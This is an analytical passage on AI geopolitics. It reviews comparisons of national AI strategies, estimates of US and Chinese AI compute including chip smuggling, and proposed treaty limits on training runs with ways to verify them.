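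A customised version of ChatGPT did the first round of coding. *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024), by the same three researchers, explains the procedure and reports a trial on the 63 UN documents. The researchers gave the model academic guides to the method and instructed it to label the important passages in each document, supporting every label with a quotation. It then grouped similar labels and selected those concerned with AI, and the researchers developed the final themes by hand. The model produced more than 700 labels and made a mistake about once every 15 to 20 documents, either presenting words from its own summary as a quotation or choosing the wrong label.

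At that rate, 714 documents would contain roughly 36 to 48 errors. That is few enough to correct, but someone has to check every document to find them. Checking became harder in the spring of 2024, when the researchers moved on to NATO's documents and found that the model would now only paraphrase, so a reviewer could no longer search the original for the quoted words. Models have improved greatly since then, but a reader still needs to be able to trace each label back to a passage. The researchers also ran a topic model on UN texts from two of the years and found broadly similar subjects. This is some reassurance that ChatGPT had not missed anything large, but it doesn't confirm individual labels.

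The full study mapped a network linking each organisation to the themes in its documents. It concluded that the four organisations' approaches complement each other more than they conflict, and proposed five fields where countries could cooperate with clear benefits and limited security concerns: agriculture, education, cybersecurity, environmental policy and healthcare. The documents include some practical examples: the WTO describes a service that sends farmers weekly advice and market prices, and the OECD reports that AI helped trucking companies use fuel 15% more efficiently.

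The claim of broad alignment goes further than the method allows. A link in the network shows only that two organisations discuss the same subject; they may want different things. NATO is interested in climate change because it makes crises worse, and the UN because it wants lower emissions, yet the network counts this as common ground on the environment. Cybersecurity is an odd choice for a field with limited security worries, given that the NATO material includes the decision that a cyberattack can trigger the alliance's mutual defence clause. The documents also contain a good deal of open rivalry, including NATO's description of an intense technological race and WTO records of growing export restrictions on AI. Half the documents come from the OECD, which, like NATO, does not include China.

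Even in healthcare, cooperation may be harder than it looks, because medical AI often depends on sharing data. In the Brookings analysis, the group with the most developed data plans, which included the United States, China, India and Japan, scored low only on exchanging data with other nations. Still, the five fields are sensible places to start. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (2026), which examines American, Chinese and European policy, also recommends narrow technical fields where practical needs create common ground.

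AIxGeo has since widened its sample. Bennett School's *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025) draws on 327 documents from the African Union, the G20, ASEAN and APEC. It introduces functional equivalence, the idea that different mechanisms can achieve the same result. For example, ASEAN's voluntary standards might reduce bias in algorithms as well as the EU's binding rules do. If so, the two regions could cooperate without adopting the same law. Documents can suggest that two mechanisms are equivalent, but confirming it would require testing systems developed under each.

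### Comparisons that officials commissioned

Two comparisons from April 2026 are more closely connected to policy. The Dutch foreign ministry commissioned one of them, *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), while the Netherlands was preparing a strategy for AI diplomacy. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, published by the Clingendael Institute, scores the United Kingdom, Denmark, France and Singapore on four axes: research on AI safety and auditing; responsibility, data privacy and sovereignty; promotion of investment; and efforts to build international consensus. The scores are judgements based on strategies, other desk research, and meetings with experts and national representatives.

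According to Heijmans and colleagues, the British government courts American investors and has a strong AI Security Institute, but has withdrawn from attempts to build international consensus. Denmark concentrates on responsible use of AI in the public sector and does less abroad. France funds many promising projects and hosts large summits, with responsibility spread over several ministries. Heijmans and colleagues consider Singapore the most useful model for the Netherlands because it is also small and cares about safe adoption, and has chosen a few industries to specialise in. Singapore also prefers to start with bilateral and technical cooperation before attempting anything broader.

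A Dutch diplomat could conclude from this, for example, that Britain might be a good partner for testing AI models but a doubtful co-sponsor for a declaration. Heijmans and colleagues warn that most of the policies are too new to evaluate, and that all four countries invest heavily in AI, which may not suit everyone. They advise the Netherlands to start from its own interests and specialities instead of copying. Because they chose these countries for their strengths and included no unsuccessful ones for comparison, it is hard to tell which policies produced the success.

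The other comparison, *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), is a preliminary study by students at the University of Pennsylvania. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) commissioned it to inform future international frameworks on military AI. It describes the policies of the United States, China, Russia, France, the United Kingdom and India separately, drawing on official documents, research and news reports. The students didn't use a common codebook, which makes the countries harder to compare but allowed them to include evidence that a civilian strategy would leave out. For example, France plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030, compared with the nearly €2.5 billion it has earmarked for its national AI strategy.

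Grantland and fellow students found that fear of falling behind has become the main reason for adopting military AI, even in Britain and France. They recommend that states ban AI from making key decisions about the use of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and require human approval for any decision to kill. They report that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI signed its declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did. They say China refused because the United States did, but give no evidence that China would otherwise have signed.

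The two commissions show that officials want comparisons of this kind, but not that a negotiator has used one. The AIxGeo proposals are still only recommendations.

### What shared wording is worth

Governments may agree in these documents because agreeing commits them to little. Strategies seldom bind the governments that publish them, let alone their successors. Faveri and Bhasin's figures largely support this explanation. Of the 74 strategies, 68 endorse ethical AI, but fewer than 35 include respect for human dignity, and fewer than 30 concentrate on legislation and regulation. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly lists the same broad objectives for every jurisdiction it covers, from preventing harm to protecting national security. The priorities and trade-offs differ between jurisdictions, and negotiators would have to argue about the trade-offs.

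Defenders of text comparison reply that shared wording at least gives negotiators a starting draft. A government will find it awkward to reject a phrase it has already published, and a common text can spread without anyone enforcing it. Faveri and Bhasin found that African countries' strategies closely match the African Union's, and suggest that governments with little AI expertise used it as a blueprint. The African Union may also have borrowed from national strategies, because Mauritius, Egypt and others published theirs before it adopted its own in 2024. By contrast, the Nordic and Baltic countries' joint strategy is so general that it shares little with their national plans beyond broad values.

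A starting draft is most useful where a misunderstanding would do little harm, as in a joint programme for training teachers. In a security agreement, a shared term can hide the real dispute, as "ground troops" did in the Vienna talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The term "explainable AI" could cause similar trouble, since an explanation that satisfies an officer reviewing a target may not help a patient questioning a diagnosis. Strategies are therefore useful for choosing subjects and drafting text, as the sceptics' opponents argue, but the sceptics are right to doubt that they predict what a government will do.

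Anyone relying on a national AI strategy should also look at the money behind it. Denmark and France both promise to develop talent and spread the use of AI. Denmark's 2024 strategy comes with about €18 million over several years, including money from a research reserve, while France has earmarked roughly 140 times as much for a population about 11 times as large. But a strategy's budget can mislead because it may leave out other funding. A private foundation paid for most of Gefion, Denmark's AI supercomputer, and a Singaporean state body has supported a family of language models, SEA-LION, that the national strategy does not mention. Inventories of funded projects can reveal such projects. Indicators could also make governments' progress easier to follow, but *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) found only nine countries whose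 strategies used indicators or planned to define some.

The law shows which promises a government can enforce. Britain has no legislation specific to AI, and a bill to create an AI regulator is on hold, so it relies on existing agencies and general law. Danish developers have to comply with the EU's AI Act. If both countries' strategies contained the same sentence about transparency, it would have different consequences for a company in London and one in Copenhagen. Detailed comparisons of laws, such as those of Chinese and American AI rules, are therefore a better guide than the strategies to what a government could commit to.

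A country's past conduct is probably the best guide to whether it would keep a commitment. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, then refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025. The United States issued its own declaration on responsible military AI under President Biden in 2023, but declined to sign the summit text under President Trump in 2026. Joint work is harder to fake than a signature. France's AI testing institute, for example, has already worked with foreign counterparts on evaluating AI agents.

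Suppose two governments both promise in their strategies to use AI in hospitals. Before drafting an agreement, their negotiators should find out whether either health ministry has set aside money for this use, whether the law allows hospitals to send patient data abroad, and whether earlier joint projects were finished. If the law forbids the transfer, the countries could still train models separately and share the software and test results.

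## Estimating how much AI computing power each country has

Government budgets show planned purchases of AI chips but not how many have arrived. That number is hard to find because neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a full inventory, and companies seldom say how many chips they own. Researchers estimate national totals from company accounts, satellite photographs, customs records and reports of smuggling. These estimates consistently put the United States far ahead. They put China's share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 5% if they count only chips that Chinese companies obtained officially, 10% if they count the chips inside China, and 14% if they count all the chips that Chinese companies can use.

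### Company accounts

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, but not how many chips of each kind it sold. Epoch AI estimates those numbers by dividing the revenue from AI chips by their estimated prices, using company statements to work out which models Nvidia was shipping at the time. For example, revenue of $30 billion at an average price of $30,000 would mean a million chips. Epoch can check its estimates against Nvidia's disclosure that it shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million chips from the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025.

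Working out who owns the chips takes more judgement. Nvidia says about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. These are the American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which have the biggest fleets of data centres. Financial analysts have estimated how much most of them buy, and Epoch AI compares those estimates with the companies' total investment. For example, analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its investment budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%.

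Chips sold legally to China are easier to trace because Nvidia designed special models for that market to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI assigns these models to Chinese customers, adds 10 to 20% of Nvidia's A100 sales from before the rules began, and counts all of Huawei's Ascend chips as Chinese. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter, or the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips, and the five hyperscalers together owned more than 70%.

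The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's world total includes them because Nvidia originally sold them, but its breakdown probably lists them under "other" owners, such as small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI also credits rented chips to the cloud provider rather than the company using them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their compute, count as owning very little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate dataset that estimates how much compute the leading developers use, but it is organised by company, not by country.

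### Satellite photographs and permits

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because the equipment that cools its chips usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation close together, a combination that distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. Its researchers usually start from a news report or a permit. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

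The next step is to identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The researchers multiply this by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment. The result is the power available to the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model put the total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listing the flow of cooling water implied almost exactly the same figure.

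To estimate the number of chips from a facility's power, the researchers need to know which chips it uses. They usually infer this from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. An H100 draws 700 watts, but figures from the cloud company CoreWeave imply that it needs about 1,470 watts including its share of servers and networking. At that rate, 100 MW would support roughly 68,000 H100s.

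About 80% of Epoch's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The model's initial estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also notes that Epoch's public method does not explain the image analysis in detail, so other teams might struggle to repeat that step.

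Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works in a country that discloses little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the clearing of the land to October 2023. In June 2025 the first building was complete, and coloured streaks on images of its cooling fans indicated that they were turning. By March 2026 a second building had cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not yet count it as fully operational because no vapour was rising from them and a crane still stood overhead. It was counted as fully operational in May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building followed in August, bringing the site to an estimated 170 MW and 81,000 H100e.

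That estimate depends on identifying the chips correctly. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article on Epoch's findings, Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. It gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, while Epoch's figures for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which uses Nvidia chips, imply about 860. An analyst who assumed Horinger used Nvidia chips would have estimated nearly 150,000 H100e from the same cooling towers. The power estimate looks sound. The cooling equipment of the site's four AI buildings, including one not yet running, suggests 286 MW, compared with 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators.

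*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) calculates that Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even if Horinger had 1.4 times the estimated compute, it would still have less than 10% of Colossus 2's. The comparison between the two sites is therefore fairly reliable, but it is weaker evidence about the two countries, because Horinger is not China's largest AI site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100e. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, may be using that campus, but this is speculation.

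Adding up known sites does not give a national total either. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its directory covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Many data centres below 100 MW are missing. For an economic analysis, Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data on AI clusters but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned expansion.

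### Customs records

Importers have to declare goods of every size, so customs records can cover chips that satellites would miss. In principle, a country's new compute is what it imports and makes, minus what it exports, but many chips cross borders inside other products. The United States reported importing only $40 billion worth of chips in 2023, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Together with domestic production, that would account for only about half of the chips the country consumed. Much of the rest presumably arrived in servers, phones and other products, so the customs category for chips is not enough to estimate AI compute.

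Epoch AI launched an estimate of each country's AI computing power in October 2026, combining customs records with data on domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, breaks down the American share by year, with 60 to 63% annually from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the compute, because many of its chips are slow.

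Customs records show a shipment's next destination, which may not be its final one. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Malaysia was building data centres, but it was also a known route for smuggling chips to China, and either could explain the increase.

Comparing two countries' trade records can help reveal smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. This explanation is plausible because the exporter has a legal reason to hide the shipment, while the importer can declare it, since China does not prohibit the sale of these chips.

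Such gaps can also have more innocent causes. Countries may classify the same machine differently, or one may record where goods were made while the other records where they were going. If the whole gap were AI servers, it would amount to roughly 180,000 H100e at the prices in the largest smuggling case. Some of these chips may well be the ones in indictments, so this figure cannot simply be added to other estimates.

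### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) makes two estimates of chip smuggling into China. One is based on chips that left the legal supply chain outside China, and the other on chips on sale within China. Nearly every smuggled chip should go through both diversion and resale, so the two estimates should be similar.

The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100e, nearly 90% of it from two cases. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 went to China,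 that would be a diversion of about 111,000 H100e.

Neither case is proven. The Supermicro indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, though it alleges that most of the servers went there. Epoch therefore models the value of the servers that reached China as a range from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also applies a general discount, assuming that about 80% of what is reported is accurate.

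The model then adds an estimate of undetected smuggling. Epoch's median assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The 90% range is 10 to 80%, although a footnote to the study gives the upper bound as 60%. This assumption affects the diversion estimate more than any other. Suppose that 150,000 H100e of the alleged chips really reached China. Total smuggling would be 600,000 H100e if a quarter was detected, 1.5 million if a tenth was, and less than 190,000 if 80% was. Epoch ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain quantity, which gave a median diversion estimate of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

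The resale estimate is the number of sellers multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. Epoch assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when there was less reporting on their number. It generally assumes that each seller handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Using a middle value from each 2024 range, Epoch's method gives 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, who would have sold 120,000 chips in total.

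Epoch's actual result is higher because a few very large sellers can add a lot to the total. The model allows for especially large sellers between April and July 2025, after the US restricted sales of the H20, Nvidia's main chip for China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled in those months. Epoch also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass resellers because the final users arrange the imports themselves. The resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

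Finally, Epoch averages the simulated values from the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. This produces the headline median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either of the original ones, which would be justified if the two estimates had unrelated errors. But they share several cases and some news reports, so the interval is probably somewhat too narrow. Epoch also writes that the total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, but its own interval implies a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

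Two earlier estimates give lower medians. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds an estimate for 2025.

| Period | Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
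| 2024 | Epoch AI | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 480,000 | 189,000–1.29 million |
| Both years | ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 663,000 | 294,000–1.59 million |

Much of the disagreement between Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates is about which chips were smuggled. Over the two years, Epoch's median is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips, but 47% higher in H100 equivalents. Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk also counts every chip in the CNAS estimate as an H100, although about a third were A100s, which are less than a third as fast.

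The three estimates are not independent, so the overlap between them is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch based much of its resale model on the CNAS method, so a mistake by CNAS about the number of sellers would affect all three. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

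Counting only documented shipments avoids these assumptions but finds very little. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low, and they are far below the billions of dollars in the indictments and the customs gap. Still, a traceable shipment may be more useful to investigators than a good national estimate, because they can follow it to a specific company.

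### Location, ownership and use

ChinaTalk includes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance, among the foreign computing available to Chinese companies. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, an estimate based on customs data would count them as Malaysian, one based on ownership as American, and one based on use as Chinese, and all three would be correct. A government that wants to know which chips it could inspect needs an estimate by location, while one that wants to know what Chinese developers can train needs an estimate by use.

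Epoch's two figures for China, 10% by location and just over 5% by ownership, both exclude rented foreign capacity, which may be China's largest single source of compute. ChinaTalk estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents: about 1.03 million rented abroad, 904,000 made domestically, 460,000 bought legally and 452,000 smuggled.

The figure for rented chips is also the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. It recommends that the US government require cloud companies to identify their customers, and hopes the government already has a better, secret estimate.

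ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use foreign chips for large-scale training, because signals take too long to travel. But this delay seems unlikely to prevent training if the data are already at the foreign site. Fortune (2025) relays a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there and take them home. The Malaysian government said it was checking the report.

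The choice of measure makes less difference for the United States. Seven American companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and the developer xAI) owned about 78% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. This is a little more than the 72% located in the country, presumably because American companies also own data centres abroad.

Uncertainty about smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI computing power uncertain too. The smuggling cases in Epoch's study amount to nearly 300,000 H100e, which the study equates to about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made. That implies China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal purchases and domestic production. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was around 20 million.

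| Smuggled chips (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | China's share of the world | Smuggled part of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 1.49 million | 7% | 19% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | 9% | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 2.8 million | 14% | 57% |

The median share of 9% is close to the 10% from customs data, which suggests that smuggling explains much of the difference between the location and ownership figures. The match is imperfect evidence because the customs data run into 2026 and may cover Chinese chipmakers that the ownership data leave out.

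The number of chips China has imported legally or made itself is also uncertain. Using ChinaTalk's lowest and highest figures instead of 1.2 million widens the range for China's share to between 6 and 16%. The United States, at 72%, would then have between 4.5 and 12 times as much compute on its soil as China. That range is narrow enough to help an official decide whether export rules still leave China well behind, but it doesn't show whether smuggling is a minor source of China's chips or the main one.

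Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips to the median in the table brings the compute that China can use to about 2.9 million H100e, or 14% of the world's. The highest share in the table is also 14%, but this is a coincidence because that figure excludes rented chips. ChinaTalk's range for its own total is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, or 9 to 24% of the world's stock. It seems to have added up the low ends of its four estimates, then the high ends. That makes the range too wide, unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction.

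A companion ChinaTalk article also estimated about 2.8 million H100e, working backwards from the compute that Chinese developers would need to train and run their models. The two writers worked separately, so their agreement is some evidence for the figure, although ChinaTalk is confident in it only to within an order of magnitude.

China has published at least one total for its AI compute. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that gave 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). That is about 800,000 H100 equivalents if the figure counts 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit operations, which chips perform at half the speed. A treaty declaration would have to specify which type of operation it counted.

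Most of these figures describe China's position around the end of 2025. A newer study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's usable compute at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press article on China's use of foreign clouds. Dividing the 4.6 million by the old world stock of 20 million would overstate China's share, at 23%, because the rest of the world's stock has also grown. The compute sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

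### A wide gap in compute and a narrow gap in models

China has much less computing power than the United States, but its best models are only slightly behind in the comparison in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI. The comparison uses Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026).

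The American model's lead of 39 points means that voters would prefer it about 56% of the time, assuming the usual scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The Index expresses the lead as 2.7%, but this percentage is hard to interpret because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The gap was only 5 points in February 2025, so American models did not lose ground over the following year.

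Arena scores are based on voters' preferences, which may miss differences on harder tasks. Newer estimates based on dozens of tests put China's best models about six and a half months behind America's. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, did significantly worse than the latest American models in a joint US–UK assessment of cyber skills. The gap between the two countries' models is therefore larger than it appears from Arena scores, but still small compared with the gap in compute.

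The Institute for Progress has tried to explain how both gaps can exist. It estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, which by itself would put American models about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds only about three months to the lead. A developer with less compute can often reach the same result a little later, as chips and methods improve.

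According to the Institute, China recovers roughly half of those 13 months through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, leaving the gap of six and a half months measured in tests. China has rejected American accusations that its developers distill models maliciously. The 13-month figure is less certain than the measured gap because it is a calculation of what the gap would have been without distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the factor of 16 as the ratio of all AI computing power, but Heffernan and ServerNews both apply it to training, which fits better with the national shares above.

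The compute gap matters most for policies that work through chips, because it gives Washington something to withhold or trade. China can't easily close the gap alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, it estimates that Huawei would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

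Compute also limits how much a country can do with a good model. If two countries had equally capable models, the one with ten times the compute could serve far more customers and run far more AI agents. China's disadvantage in running models is smaller than its H100e total suggests. Its companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because the chip is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. Chinese companies can also run models on rented chips abroad. The Institute for Progress expects foreign clouds to supply China with 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, and has urged American policymakers to tighten the limits on this access.

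The model gap matters more for policies that depend on what China's best systems can do. If an American developer finds that its newest model can break into well-defended computer networks, other governments may have only about six months before a Chinese model can do the same. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their best models. Six months might be enough to repair the most important software, but a chip restriction introduced then would probably come too late. A small gap is also a reason to include Chinese developers in safety agreements now, even though they have far fewer chips.

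People also draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate of the American lead over China. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, put it at six to nine months and argued that the United States should not slow down because every month matters. 80,000 Hours replies that China keeps up partly by using American chips and learning from American models, so slowing the American industry would also slow China.

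The Institute's figures partly support this reply. If distillation has cut China's lag from about 13 months to six and a half, Chinese developers would have less to copy from a leader that slowed down. They would still have their own researchers and at least a million H100e inside China, so they would probably overtake a leader that stopped, though it would take longer than six and a half months.

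## Proposed treaty limits on AI training and the chip inventories they need

A government that expects a rival to overtake it is unlikely to stop training large models on its own, but it might stop if the rival stopped too and could prove it. Several groups have drafted agreements on that principle. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before learning how to control it. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement. But the draft includes specific numbers, which make it possible to work out what two rivals would have to count and how far public evidence would help them.

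### A ban on large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition of states under an Executive Council whose two initial members would be the United States and China. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the system from day to day. They think a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and someone else might catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused. They therefore want nearly every state to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while other countries would normally be unable to buy any. For Taiwan, they suggest copying the three-way agreement under which it admits international inspectors to its nuclear facilities,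 even though it does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, because developers have already released many powerful models and cannot take them back. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to its code and data, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

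These limits are low. Switzerland's first large Apertus model used almost seven times as much training compute as the proposed ban would allow, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models worldwide had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. Training methods also improve, so reaching a given capability takes about a third as many operations each year as the year before. After three years of such progress, a run of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP could match one of 10^24 FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

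To enforce the limits on training, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Each country would register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The memory rule covers slower chips such as Nvidia's H20. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the threshold by accident. By the draft's calculation, a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

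The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments would have 120 days to complete it and would update it every 90 days. They would announce any transfer of chips two weeks in advance. Companies could keep their chips, but only in declared facilities that inspectors could visit.

An appendix sets out how authorities would find the clusters, starting with the largest. They would secure those above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Clusters of 16 would follow in the second year, which conflicts with the 120 days in the treaty text. Satellite images and data on electricity use would be most helpful for finding large sites. For smaller ones, investigators would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews, whistleblowers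 and knowledge of the black market.

Once inspectors had found the chips, they would have to check what the chips were doing. The draft allows for resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match. Training requires far more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so slower connections could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If the technical body could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

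Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much AI research. Models have improved a great deal since then. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that checking what a model is used for is harder than checking whether someone is training a new one, and that every year of further progress makes the job harder.

NIPP, an American security think tank, rejects the whole approach. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and its inputs as a matter of industrial competition between countries, and argues that the arms control method of counting and capping weapons does not suit AI. Chips are one of those inputs, and they can be counted, as MIRI's draft proposes. But the objection does explain why a limit on training would be so politically difficult, since it would also hold back civilian uses.

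### What inspectors could check

Two studies from July 2025 examine how governments could verify such limits. One, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that chips are used as declared and that those uses are permitted. They must also check for undeclared use, whether in known data centres or unknown ones.

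They propose six "layers" of verification for this. Each could in principle be sufficient on its own, so using several would protect against the failure of any one.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
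| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work done, which must match the declarations | The analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
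| National intelligence | Each government collects its own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

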